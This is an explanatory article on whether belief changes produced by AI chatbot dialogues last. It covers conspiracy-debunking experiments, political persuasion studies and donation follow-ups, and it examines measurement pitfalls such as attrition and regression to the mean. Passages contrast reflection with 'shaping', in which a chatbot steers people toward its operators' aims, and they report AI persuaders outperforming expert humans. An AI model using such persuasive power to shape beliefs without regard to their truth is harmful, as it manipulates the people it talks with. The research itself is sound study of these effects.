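# Whether belief changes produced by AI dialogue persist and are later endorsed

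## What lasting change and later endorsement mean, and how studies measure them

Since about 2024, psychologists and political scientists have used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to run experiments on persuasion. A participant talks with a model for a few minutes, and the researchers measure what the participant believes before and after. Many of these conversations change people's beliefs. Researchers less often measure beliefs again weeks or months later to see whether the change lasted, and they even more rarely ask participants what they think of it.

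In an invented case resembling the best-known of these experiments, a man who has believed for years that NASA staged the moon landings talks with a chatbot for eight minutes. Its replies address the evidence he finds most convincing, and he drops the belief. Two months later he still rejects it and is glad he gave it up. He may have reasoned his way out of a mistake, or the chatbot may have led him to the view its operators wanted and also caused him to be glad about the change.

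People easily confuse three claims about this man. The first is that the change lasted, which depends only on what he believes now and what he would have believed without the conversation. The second is that he endorses the new belief, meaning that he holds it and, on consideration, judges it correct. The third is that he endorses the process, meaning that he knows how the change was brought about and approves of it. He might later learn that researchers had instructed the model to talk him out of his theory and had given it his written reasons and confidence score before the conversation began. He might not mind, or he might feel manipulated and still think that the landings were real. Another participant might return to the old belief while thinking the conversation was fair. Evidence for one of these claims therefore does not establish the others, and philosophers disagree about how much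 even informed approval proves.

### The standard experiment

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024) used a design that many later studies share. Each participant described a conspiracy theory and the evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the answer into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). This sentence states the focal belief, the belief that the dialogue is meant to change. The researchers excluded participants who rated it below 50, since those participants did not hold the belief.

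The researchers then randomly assigned about 60% of participants to a debunking dialogue, in which the model is instructed to argue against the participant's unfounded belief. The dialogue had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. The other 40%, the control group, talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. All participants knew they were talking with an AI. They then rated the focal belief again, and the researchers asked them for the same rating in follow-ups ten days and two months later. Some other experiments instead use a promoting dialogue, in which the model is instructed to argue for an unfounded belief.

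Studies include a control group because beliefs change even without the dialogue. People read the news, get bored with a topic, or use the rating scale a little differently from one day to the next. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so any later difference between them comes from the dialogue. Persistence therefore means that treated and control participants still differ at follow-up, even if the treated participants' ratings have changed since the dialogue.

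Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, include the comparison group in their definition of a lasting effect. They reanalysed an experiment in which personalised AI dialogues corrected misconceptions about psychology, with a follow-up after two months. They point out that the gap between the treated and comparison groups can change because either group changes.

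### How much of the change is left

The most direct summary is the retention share, which is the treatment effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect among the same people. Here is an invented example, with average belief on the 0–100 scale.

| | Before | Right after | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated group | 80 | 60 | 66 |
| Control group | 80 | 78 | 77 |
| Difference | 0 | 18 | 11 |

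The immediate effect is 18 points and the follow-up effect is 11, so the retention share is 11/18, or 61%. Six of the seven lost points came from treated people's scores rising again, and one came from controls' scores falling slightly. Someone who looked only at the treated group would see a 20-point drop shrink to 14 points and report that 70% of the change lasted.

The immediate effect and the follow-up effect also need to be measured among the same people. Suppose the participants who came back were the ones the dialogue had moved most, so the immediate effect among them was 22 points. The retention share is then 50%, even though the follow-up figures are the same.

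For example, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. A retention share doesn't show how large the remaining effect is, though. If a third of a fifteen-point shift persists, the remaining five points are still more than a two-point shift that persists in full.

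A different number often appears in its place, and readers can easily mistake it for a retention share. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, faced a problem of statistical power: a partly faded effect in a smaller returning sample is hard to tell from zero. Their answer was to regress each person's change at follow-up on that person's immediate change. Write $t_0$, $t_1$ and $t_2$ for the ratings before the dialogue, right after it and at follow-up:

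$$(t_2 - t_0) = b_0 + b_1 (t_1 - t_0) + b_2 t_0$$

The persistence coefficient, $b_1$, would be 1 if everyone kept their whole change and 0 if later attitudes were unrelated to the immediate change. Lin and colleagues ran simulations across 400 combinations of settings, and $b_1$ was statistically significant in 85% of them, compared with 41% for a plain comparison of the groups at follow-up. In their American election data, the coefficient for candidate preference was 0.34 and clearly above zero, while the plain comparison gave a surviving effect of 26% of the original, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

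This method has more statistical power, but $b_1$ is not a treatment effect, because it pools everyone who changed for any reason, including members of the control group. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is correlational, but argue that outside causes had little time to affect it because only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, report a case where the two methods give different results. They ran debunking dialogues about the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk and a month later asked the same people about a church shooting that had happened since. The treated and control groups did not differ significantly in their suspicions about the shooting (a gap of 0.46 points, with a confidence interval from −3.30 to 2.37), but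 the persistence coefficient was 12% and statistically significant. They call the coefficient suggestive evidence only, which seems right.

Random error in the ratings is another reason why a coefficient of 0.34 does not by itself establish that a third of a persuasive effect survived. Suppose that steady opinions vary between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, that each rating adds its own independent random error with a standard deviation of 10, and that a dialogue opens an 18-point gap between two equal groups which vanishes completely by follow-up. The retention share is zero, but the regression still yields a coefficient of about 0.31, because the second rating captures part of each person's steady opinion that the first one missed, and that opinion is still there a month later. Had the whole gap survived, the coefficient would have been about 0.62. Lin and colleagues' simulations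 could not show this problem because they added random error to the follow-up rating but not to the first two. Independent errors are a harsh assumption, since someone who answers the same question twice in ten minutes probably remembers the first answer. If the first two errors are identical, the false signal disappears.

### What can distort a follow-up

Dropout is the most obvious threat. Differential attrition occurs when groups lose participants at different rates or lose different kinds of people, and it can begin before the conversation is over. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment on unfolding events, after the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life, 32 people quit the debunking dialogue, 3 quit the irrelevant chat, and nobody quit a third condition in which participants read a list of facts. The second study in *Just the Facts* (2026) had a smaller imbalance. Excluding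 technical failures, 3.72% left the full debunking dialogue before giving a second rating, compared with 0.98% of controls. The paper's first study had no such imbalance. If the people who leave are those the dialogue irritates, results from those who remain will overstate its effect.

Researchers have several repairs, and they differ in how much they assume.

- They can treat everyone who fails to return as having gone back to their original belief. Lin and colleagues did this for the 16% they lost, and the coefficient of 0.34 fell to 0.25.
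- They can weight the people who do return, so that someone who resembles the absentees counts for more. A month after the Kirk experiment, treated participants scored 3.33 points lower than controls on a set of popular conspiracy beliefs, a just-significant result. With weights the gap was 2.34 points and no longer significant.
- They can compute bounds. In the Kirk follow-up 85.7% of treated believers came back and 81.6% of controls. The method removes the surplus from the treated group twice, once taking out the highest scorers and once the lowest, and reports both answers. The effect came out somewhere between 1.06 and 5.72 points, before allowing for sampling error, and the allowance stretched the range past zero.

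Equal dropout rates are reassuring but don't rule out bias, because two groups can each lose a third of their members and still lose different kinds of people.

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. After eight minutes of argument against a theory, a participant can probably guess the purpose of the next question. Costello and colleagues reply that earlier tests found no meaningful demand effects in anonymous online experiments, and that hardly anyone would remember what the researchers seemed to want one or two months later. This is a good response to the concern that participants want to please researchers, but a weaker one to the concern that they want to be consistent, since those who remember saying they had changed their minds may simply say so again.

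Asking people the same question twice also affects their answers. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) followed participants in three countries for a week. In the United States, the apparent persistence was a boost on items that people had already seen, and it appeared in every condition, with or without a chatbot.

Regression to the mean can lower ratings without any persuasion. If researchers select people because they gave a high rating, some of those ratings were high partly by chance, and the next ones will be lower on average. Any study that admits only believers has this problem, and a control group selected in the same way corrects for most of it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), control participants who had started above 5 on the rating scale gave lower ratings at the follow-up more than two weeks later,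 though nobody had argued with them. Participants whose ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed at their new level. The paper concludes that the persuasion lasted. It may well have, but the gap between the groups narrowed because the control group's ratings fell, and a retention share would count that as partial decay.

"No significant decay" means that the data did not rule out zero decay, and small or noisy studies often can't rule it out. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an immediate effect of 0.187 scale points, a nearly identical effect after 14 days and a retention ratio of 1.02. The confidence interval for the difference between the two effects runs from −0.092 to 0.091, so the effect might have shrunk or grown by about half in two weeks. To claim that nothing faded, researchers have to specify in advance the largest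 loss they would consider negligible and then show that the interval excludes anything bigger.

### Reflection and shaping

Even if a study meets all these requirements and the man who gave up his moon-landing theory has changed his mind for good, the change could be due to either reflection or shaping. Reflection here means a change of mind that depends on the person's own assessment of reasons and would respond to better ones. If he changed his mind this way, he would have been less convinced had the chatbot's case contained a serious flaw, and he would reconsider if strong new evidence appeared. Shaping means a change of mind that follows the influencer's aim and would have occurred whether or not the reasons were good. In that case, an equally fluent conversation would have strengthened his belief in the hoax if the operators had wanted it to.

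Both definitions depend on what would have happened in a conversation he did not have. His rating of 20 out of 100 at two months and his being glad are consistent with either one. The two definitions also may not cover every case, because a person can weigh arguments carefully when somebody else has chosen which arguments he sees.

Costello and colleagues take the two-month durability of their participants' belief changes as a sign that people seriously considered the arguments. They rely on an older psychological theory that attitudes last longer when they come from careful thought than from superficial cues. A sceptic could accept that the changes lasted but reject this inference, since a well-chosen falsehood that someone has thought about carefully might last just as long.

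## Follow-up studies of dialogues that argue against conspiracy beliefs

Most of the evidence that debunking dialogues have lasting effects comes from one group, the participants in the first of the two experiments that Costello and colleagues published in *Science*. The researchers asked them about their focal belief again after ten days and after two months. Several experiments have since reproduced the immediate effect, but few researchers have asked the same people about their belief again later.

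### The two experiments in *Science*

Psychologists have long considered conspiracy beliefs hard to change. On one influential account, people adopt these beliefs to meet needs such as control, certainty, security or a feeling of being unique, and facts will not persuade them to give up a belief they need. Costello and colleagues suspected instead that rebuttals fail because they don't address each person's particular reasons. Two people who both think that a plot killed President Kennedy may rely on completely different evidence, and a standard rebuttal may address neither person's evidence. A language model can respond to whatever a particular person brings up.

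The researchers instructed GPT-4 Turbo to "very effectively persuade users to stop believing" the theory, and they gave it each participant's belief rating and written reasons. They also instructed it to hold a conversation in which people could reflect on their beliefs and change them. Participants knew they were talking with an AI, but the paper does not mention telling them about these instructions in advance.

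The first experiment ran in January 2024, and its analysis covered 774 Americans. Belief in the focal theory fell 16.8 points further in the treated group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). These participants had rated fifteen popular conspiracy theories before naming their own, and the list may have reminded some of them of theories they would not otherwise have mentioned. The researchers therefore dropped the list and softened the question for the second experiment, in February and March. They also disabled pasting so that participants could not easily have a chatbot write their answers. The effect was 12.3 points (10.07 to 14.72). All effect sizes given here for the two experiments come from the accepted manuscript and predate a correction in 2026.

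For 303 participants, the theory they named closely resembled one they had already rated on the list, so the researchers had a rating from before they wrote out their reasons. The effect on those ratings was 12.0 points, which suggests that the writing task did not create it.

Costello and colleagues summarise the effect as a reduction in belief of about 20%. This figure is the fall in the average rating relative to its starting value, not the share of people who abandoned the theory. In the first experiment, the treated group's average rating fell by 21%, from about 84 to about 66. On the rating scale, 75 meant "probably true" and 50 meant "uncertain", so the average treated person went from fairly sure of the theory to leaning towards it.

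People also varied widely around that average. Of the treated participants, 27.4% ended below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of controls, so nearly three quarters of the treated group still rated their theory at 50 or above. If, for illustration, those who crossed the midpoint fell by 50 points on average, they would account for about three quarters of the group's total decline, and everyone else would have fallen by about 6 points on average. The Wall Street Journal wrote, in its introduction to an interview with Rand carried by To Vima, that most participants changed their minds and still held their new views two months later. But fewer than three in ten changed their minds, if that means coming to think the theory more likely false than true.

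People who cared most about their theory changed their beliefs less. Among those who gave their theory the highest importance rating, the effect was 5.84 points, with an interval that almost reached zero (0.33 to 11.35). The effect was larger among people who trusted AI and, in the second experiment, among people who trusted institutions. This pattern is compatible with people weighing the evidence, since it is reasonable to give more weight to a source you trust, but it means that the quality of the arguments was not the only thing that mattered.

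The arguments seem to have been mostly accurate. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims from representative conversations and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. The dialogues also reduced belief less when a theory was closer to the truth. In the second experiment, the effect was 16.28 points for the theories that GPT-4 Turbo rated most implausible and a non-significant 5.47 points for those it rated one step short of highly plausible. About 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra programme, and their belief did not fall significantly.

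This is some evidence that the change depends on reasons. But the group with true theories had fewer than twenty people, and their interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. It is also unclear whether participants noticed that the case against their theories was weak, or whether the model failed to argue against something true despite its instructions.

### After ten days and two months

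The ten-day survey had 631 respondents and the two-month survey 529, all from the first experiment. Costello and colleagues found no significant change in the treated group's focal belief between the end of the dialogue and either follow-up. The estimated change at two months is 0.03 points (−2.24 to 2.31). For the ten-day follow-up, the manuscript reports a change of 0.63 with an interval from −2.72 to 1.46. These figures are inconsistent, because the estimate should be the midpoint of the interval, which is −0.63. The obvious explanation is a missing minus sign. Both intervals are narrow enough to exclude a rebound of more than 3 points, whether the earlier score was subtracted from the later one or the reverse. The immediate fall in belief was about 18 points.

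This analysis compares treated people's ratings with their own earlier ratings, so it does not give a retention share. The statistical model also uses the immediate ratings of people who never came back. This is standard practice, and it gives the right answer if people who left would have answered much like people with similar earlier ratings who stayed. The manuscript includes only a limited check of this assumption, which found that treated participants who returned did not differ from those who stayed away in how strongly they had believed the theory before the dialogue. That check can't rule out the more worrying possibility that the people whom the dialogue moved most were the most likely to return.

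Dropout was almost equal in the two groups, at about 16% in each after ten days and at 32.1% of treated participants and 31.1% of controls after two months. When Costello and colleagues assumed that everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original belief, the effect was still 12.70 points (9.47 to 15.93). However, they put the share of missing people at 14%, which is close to the ten-day dropout rate but less than half the two-month rate. If the participants who completed the two-month follow-up kept the full 16.8 points and the missing 32% kept nothing, the average effect would be roughly 11 points, two thirds of the original. The change persists even on this pessimistic assumption, but the manuscript's phrase "virtually undiminished" would no longer describe it.

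The researchers also asked again about the fifteen popular theories, leaving out any that matched a participant's focal belief. The model had not argued against these theories, so any effect on them is a spillover. Treated participants' average belief in these theories fell by 3.05 points right after the dialogue, while the controls' average rose by 1.64. Two months later, the treated group's average was still 2.46 points below its starting level.

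The spillover was larger for theories on the list that a participant had believed. Treated participants' ratings of these theories fell by 9.39 points and controls' by 3.32. The controls' fall is probably regression to the mean, since this analysis selects initial ratings above the midpoint. The difference between the groups was about 6 points at first and 5.34 points (2.29 to 8.40) after two months, so almost 90% of it remained if dropout did not distort the result.

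The second experiment had no follow-up, but the researchers asked participants what they intended to do. Treated participants were more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory (a standardised effect of 0.39) and to ignore or argue against people who believed it (0.42). Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory did not fall significantly, and few had been willing in the first place.

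The researchers also tried to measure behaviour by having GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory and giving the participant the chance to sign it. Crowd workers later checked the petitions and found that about half did not oppose the theory. One participant thought the government was hiding aliens, and the model wrote a petition for more transparency about aliens. The researchers discarded the measure, so the experiment did not establish whether the dialogue changed what people did, that day or later.

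### The expression of concern and the correction

In June 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while a journal investigates. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the authors had learned of inconsistencies in their reporting and of faults in the public dataset that made some published values hard to reproduce. They found that the manuscript and the analysis code applied the screening criteria differently, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the published data. They gave the journal a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

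Costello said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that none of the findings or conclusions would change. The journal was still evaluating the new analysis at the time.

On 29 September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected files to their paper's public data archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). After the corrected screening, 748 participants remain in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Of these, 2,044 gave ratings both before and after the dialogue. The abstract of the accepted manuscript had counted 2,190 participants. The archive's revised abstract still reports that the dialogues reduced belief by about 20% and that the effect remained two months later, but it gives no corrected figures for the separate effects. The detailed list of corrections and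 the full code are in a companion record on Zenodo, another research repository.

Some of the problems are visible in the manuscript itself. It reports 16% dropout at ten days, when 631 people responded. That fits the corrected starting number of 748, whereas a starting number of 774 would mean 18% dropout. The manuscript also gives 529 respondents at two months, but a note to one of its charts gives 565. The numbers may differ because the chart counts only people who had also completed the ten-day survey.

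The correction keeps the original restrictions on who is included in the persistence analysis. It also uses ordinary standard errors, although the manuscript describes robust ones (which allow the spread of the data to vary between people), so the confidence intervals may change even where the estimates do not.

Excluding about 7% of the total sample could turn a real effect of zero into one of 12 or 17 points only if the exclusions were very unusual. The follow-up figures are less secure because they rest on fewer people. The authors' statement that the results match is reassuring, but it does not replace an outside check of the two-month analysis.

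### Theories about events that have just happened

A few days after a shooting, a language model has much less evidence to draw on than it has about the moon landings, which have been investigated for decades. Costello and colleagues therefore tested debunking dialogues within eleven days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and about a week after the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that the work has since appeared in *PNAS*.

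Participants talked with Google's Gemini for about seven minutes. These dialogues lowered belief in the participant's own theory by 6.95 points in the Trump experiment and 7.48 in the Kirk experiment, compared with an irrelevant chat. The effects are roughly half the size of those in *Science*, though the models and participants also differed. Reading a list of fifteen facts about the event had a much smaller effect than the dialogue. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the model generated the false claim that nobody had murdered Kirk. Only seven of these conversations were with eligible participants who held a conspiracy belief, and leaving out those seven made no real difference to the immediate effects.

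In both follow-ups, the researchers asked about other conspiracy beliefs, so the results can't show how much of the seven-point change remained. They were testing whether arguing with people about one event makes them less suspicious about the next. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors charged him with attempted assassination. The researchers surveyed 270 of the people who had held conspiracy beliefs about the first attempt. Those who had the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of expecting that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the second attempt (odds ratio 0.52, interval 0.31 to 0.84). The result was similar when people were asked whether they expected that most people would never learn the truth.

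Halving the odds of holding a view reduces the number of people who hold it by less than half. If 60% of controls had held the first of these views, an odds ratio of 0.52 would put the treated group at about 44%, which would still be a large difference after two months. About 58% of the believers returned, in nearly equal proportions from each condition, and their immediate reactions to the dialogue had not differed significantly from those of the people who did not return. Weighting the results to allow for dropout barely changed them. The study's main weaknesses are that its sample was small and that it was not preregistered, meaning the researchers had not publicly committed to their analysis beforehand.

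Costello and colleagues preregistered the Kirk follow-up, which included 872 believers, but it did not clearly replicate the earlier result. The dialogue had no significant effect on suspicions about the later church shooting, and its effect on popular conspiracy theories lost significance after weighting. Costello and colleagues suggest that the dialogue had less suspicion to reduce in the case of the shooting, since participants initially averaged 48.4 on the scale, compared with 63.2 for Kirk's assassination.

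They also report an indirect effect. The dialogue lowered suspicions about Kirk's death, and people whose suspicions had fallen further were less inclined to believe popular conspiracy theories a month later. Multiplying the estimates of these two relationships gives a reduction of 1.16 points (0.33 to 2.11). But the study did not randomise how far each person's suspicions fell, so this estimate has the same weakness as the persistence coefficient. The preregistered comparison of the groups deserves more weight, and it gives little evidence that debunking one theory protects people against the next.

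### Antisemitism, elections and independent replications

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a harder test in another respect, because they are often tied to how people see themselves and others. In a preregistered experiment, 1,224 American adults who endorsed such a theory either discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or were placed in one of two control conditions. The debunking dialogue substantially reduced their belief, and participants who had initially viewed Jews unfavourably came to view them more favourably. Announcing the study on Bluesky, Rand (2025) described the effect on belief as "durable at 1+ month". He did not give an effect size or dropout rate for the follow-up in that post, or say whether the change in attitudes towards Jews also lasted.

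In the *Science* experiments, Costello and colleagues found that belief in fraud in the 2020 presidential election fell by 10.61 points relative to controls (5.54 to 15.67). Only about 4% of participants in the first experiment, or roughly thirty people, named this theory, so the follow-ups provide almost no evidence about election denial in particular.

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) studied false beliefs about elections on a much larger scale, with 5,432 registered voters just before the 2024 election and 4,385 in a second wave one to three weeks later. They tested prebunking, which prepares people to resist false claims in advance, by having some participants read an article and others talk with a chatbot. A debunking dialogue starts from a theory the participant already believes and has explained, so a lasting effect of prebunking would not establish that debunking lasts. The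 election also took place between the two waves, and the result probably changed what many voters thought about fraud. Only a comparison with people who received no prebunking could separate its effect from the effect of the news.

The best independent support for the immediate effect comes from Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, who told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments. The article mentions no follow-up and gives no sample sizes or estimates. Two other experiments, designed to explain the immediate effect, also reproduced it. *Just the Facts* varied features of the dialogue among 1,297 participants. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found, among 955 participants, that the effect holds when people think the AI is a human.

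All the follow-ups of debunking dialogues described here come from teams that include Rand. Researchers who invent a method are usually the first to follow it up, so this is not a reason to distrust the studies. But the immediate effect is already well supported, so a two-month follow-up by an unconnected group would add more than another demonstration of that effect.

### Whether the needs behind the belief remain

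Robbie Sutton, a psychologist who studies conspiracy beliefs, objects that even if a dialogue removes a belief, the psychological needs that made it attractive remain. More replications would not settle this objection. *Engaging with Conspiracy Believers* (Douglas, 2024), which Sutton co-wrote, observes that conspiracy theories often flourish during crises, when many people are struggling. An eight-minute dialogue about a conspiracy theory will not improve those people's circumstances.

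The *Science* data give little sign that participants drifted back to their conspiracy theory or sought another, as one might expect if they still needed what the theory provided. As far as the analysis can tell, treated participants who took part in the two-month follow-up had not returned to their earlier level of belief. Their belief in other conspiracy theories had also fallen, when a search for substitutes should have raised it. These results count against the strong claim that needs make people immune to evidence, or that they will quickly reverse any change it produces.

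Sutton's objection is more modest than that, and much of it is consistent with the data. The average treated participant still rated the theory at about 66 out of 100. Someone who thinks a secret group probably runs the world may get much the same comfort from the idea as someone who is certain of it, so there may have been no unmet need to cause a relapse. The list of fifteen theories was also fixed in advance, so a participant who stopped believing in the moon-landing hoax and took up a theory not on the list would have looked like a success on every measure.

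As Sutton would predict, the effect was smaller among people who considered their theory extremely important, although importance is only a rough measure of need. People may also rate a theory as important because they have read a lot about it and have more evidence to give up.

Two uneventful months are also a weak test of a theory about crises. The two follow-ups after new acts of violence come closest to a strong test, and their results differ. People who had talked with the model about the first attempt on Trump's life were less suspicious about the second, while those who had talked with it about Kirk were about as suspicious of the church shooting as the controls were. As the papers describe them, neither those surveys nor the *Science* follow-ups measured how much control or certainty people felt they had in their lives. Costello and colleagues accept that their results do not wholly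 rule out a role for such needs. Participants may still have had these needs but stopped using that particular conspiracy theory to meet them.

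## Follow-up studies of dialogues about politics, moral judgments and donations

People seem to keep less of the change after talking with a chatbot about a policy or a candidate than after talking with one about a conspiracy theory. In two large political studies, between a quarter and two fifths of the effect remained after a month. In another, about a seventh remained after five to ten months. In the first *Science* experiment on conspiracy theories, ratings had hardly moved back after two months. In follow-ups to conversations about moral judgments, the effect seemed to grow, while researchers could no longer detect an effect from conversations about giving to charity.

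### Policy views and votes after a month

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue. The researchers drew the issues from a balanced set of 707 and decided in advance which side the model would argue, so a participant could already agree with that side. People rated their agreement before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

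A month after the first of these experiments, the researchers asked people for their views again. For conversations with GPT-4o, 36% of the immediate effect remained in one set of chats and 42% in a second set, both clearly above zero. GPT-4o's conversations had initially moved people 2.94 points (41%) further than a 200-word message from the same model. This implies an immediate effect of about 10 points, of which roughly four remained after a month.

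Lin and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change how Americans felt about the 2024 presidential candidates. Participants explained in writing whom they preferred and why, and a chatbot given this explanation then argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for about six minutes. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris on average that day, and Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where opposition supporters moved by up to ten points.

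Press accounts of the follow-ups give rounder numbers than the papers do. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), Rand, a senior author of both the American and British studies, told the news agency AFP that around half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. The figure in the British paper is lower, at 36% to 42%. The American figure matches Lin and colleagues' persistence coefficient. Their comparison of treated and control participants, which is less certain, showed about one point of the original four remaining. Rand gave AFP no follow-up figure for Canada or Poland.

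Partial decay may matter little to a political campaign, since the effect of a conversation in the last week only has to last until polling day. Right after the dialogues, about 1 in 25 American participants and 1 in 10 Canadian and Polish participants changed how they said they would vote. Rand pointed out that voting intentions can differ from actual votes.

### AI and expert persuaders after five to ten months

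The longest follow-up so far is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared how persuasive chatbots and skilled people were. Most of the researchers were at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. Each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals on three 0–100 scales and then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with an AI system or a human persuader. The researchers did not tell participants which one they were talking to. Control participants chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political.

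The human persuaders came from five groups, with these immediate effects compared with the control chat:

- 132 ordinary Prolific workers moved people by 4.7 points.
- 87 workers who had done best in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants moved them by 7.2 points.
- 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points. The debaters had chosen the ten proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them.
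- 43 of these debaters came back after a further eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. They reached 9.7 points.
- 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, moved people by 6.9 points.

The AI systems averaged 13.9 points across the first two experiments, more than every human group. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it tied with the coached debaters.

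All participants were invited back in September 2026. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people, about 69% of the original participants, rated their proposals again after five to ten months (median ten). Among these people, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero.

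The paper gives the retention shares as 14% for AI and 5% for humans. The rounded figures give nearly 15% for AI, so the paper's shares must have been calculated from unrounded ones. Neither share is precise. If the immediate effects are taken as exact, the follow-up intervals allow shares from 3% to 26% for AI and from 0% to 26% for humans. The data therefore can't establish that changes produced by AI fade more slowly. They do show that the AI's effect was still larger at follow-up, by 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). That comparison is more precise because far more people talked with a persuader than had the control chat.

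Human persuaders lost at least as much of their effect as the AI did on the same proposals over the same months, so fading is not specific to chatbots.

Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect the AI's effect to fade sooner than the debaters'. The AI's messages were about five times as long and arrived almost instantly, which may have left people less chance to think of objections, and attitudes should fade sooner without careful thought if such thought is what makes them last. The AI's effect did not fade sooner. Perhaps people thought about its messages more carefully than the messages' speed would suggest. Or perhaps how long a change lasts is a poor guide to how carefully someone thought about it, in which case the two-month result for conspiracy theories is weaker evidence of careful thought than Costello and colleagues take it to be.

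The researchers also argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as participants telling them what they want to hear. That seems right about the 1.9 points that remained, but some of the 11 points that disappeared may never have been real changes of mind. If 5 of the original 12.9 points came from participants trying to please, for example, the real change would have been 7.9 points, and 24% of it would have survived. Every other retention share in this literature also depends on how much of the immediate effect was genuine.

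The follow-up has two other weaknesses. The researchers did not preregister it, although they reused the preregistered statistical models from the original experiments. The paper also describes checks for differential attrition only for the AI's lead over human persuaders, which held up, and not for the 1.9-point effect, which is a comparison with the control group. The interval for that effect is close enough to zero that a modest imbalance in who returned could matter.

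Most of the loss probably happens early, and a small part of the change is much more stable. In the 2025 experiments, roughly 39% of the change was left after one month. If people kept losing the same proportion every month, less than 1% would be left after five months, but the other project found 14% left after a median of ten months. This pattern is only a guess, because the two projects used different models and issues, and nobody has measured the same people at several points.

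### Deep canvassing as a comparison

Before chatbots, deep canvassing was political scientists' best-known example of a single conversation producing lasting change. Canvassers listen without judging and ask people to connect an issue with their own experience. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016), canvassers visited Miami voters at home and, in conversations of about ten minutes, encouraged them to take the perspective of transgender people. Prejudice fell, and the reduction was still present three months later.

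This looks better than what chatbots have achieved on policy, but none of the AI experiments on policy measured attitudes at three months. If their effects decline steadily between one month and ten, between 14% and 40% would remain at three months. The outcomes also differ, and warmth towards a group of people may be more stable than a view of a policy. Broockman and Kalla also studied people who opened the door to a stranger and talked face to face, whereas the canvassers in the 2026 study were fundraisers typing to someone they could not see.

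Deep canvassing has not worked especially well in text. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, models instructed to use it persuaded people less than models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. In the 2026 study, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or reflective listening than on facts in 71% of conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. Both results concern only the immediate effect, however. A method that persuades people less at first could still have a larger effect after three months, and testing this would require a follow-up that compares the methods.

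### Donations after four and a half months

The fourth experiment in the 2026 study measured real donations. Its 2,888 participants each had a conversation of about ten minutes. Some talked with Claude Opus 4.6 and others with one of 18 canvassers, while a control group talked about something non-political. Participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, so the choice of charity should have favoured the canvassers.

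Compared with the control chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and chose again how much to donate. Hackenburg and colleagues no longer detected an effect of either conversation. The AI's lead over the canvassers had shrunk from 14.7 pence to 1.4 (−2.2 to 5.0). Even at the top of that interval, only about a third of the lead would remain.

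People who gave nothing the second time had not necessarily changed their minds about the charity. Some may have felt they had already done their share. Others may still have thought well of Save the Children but needed a new appeal before donating again. The follow-up measured a decision to donate, so it can't distinguish a belief that faded from one that no longer led to action.

### A moral-judgment study in which the effect grew

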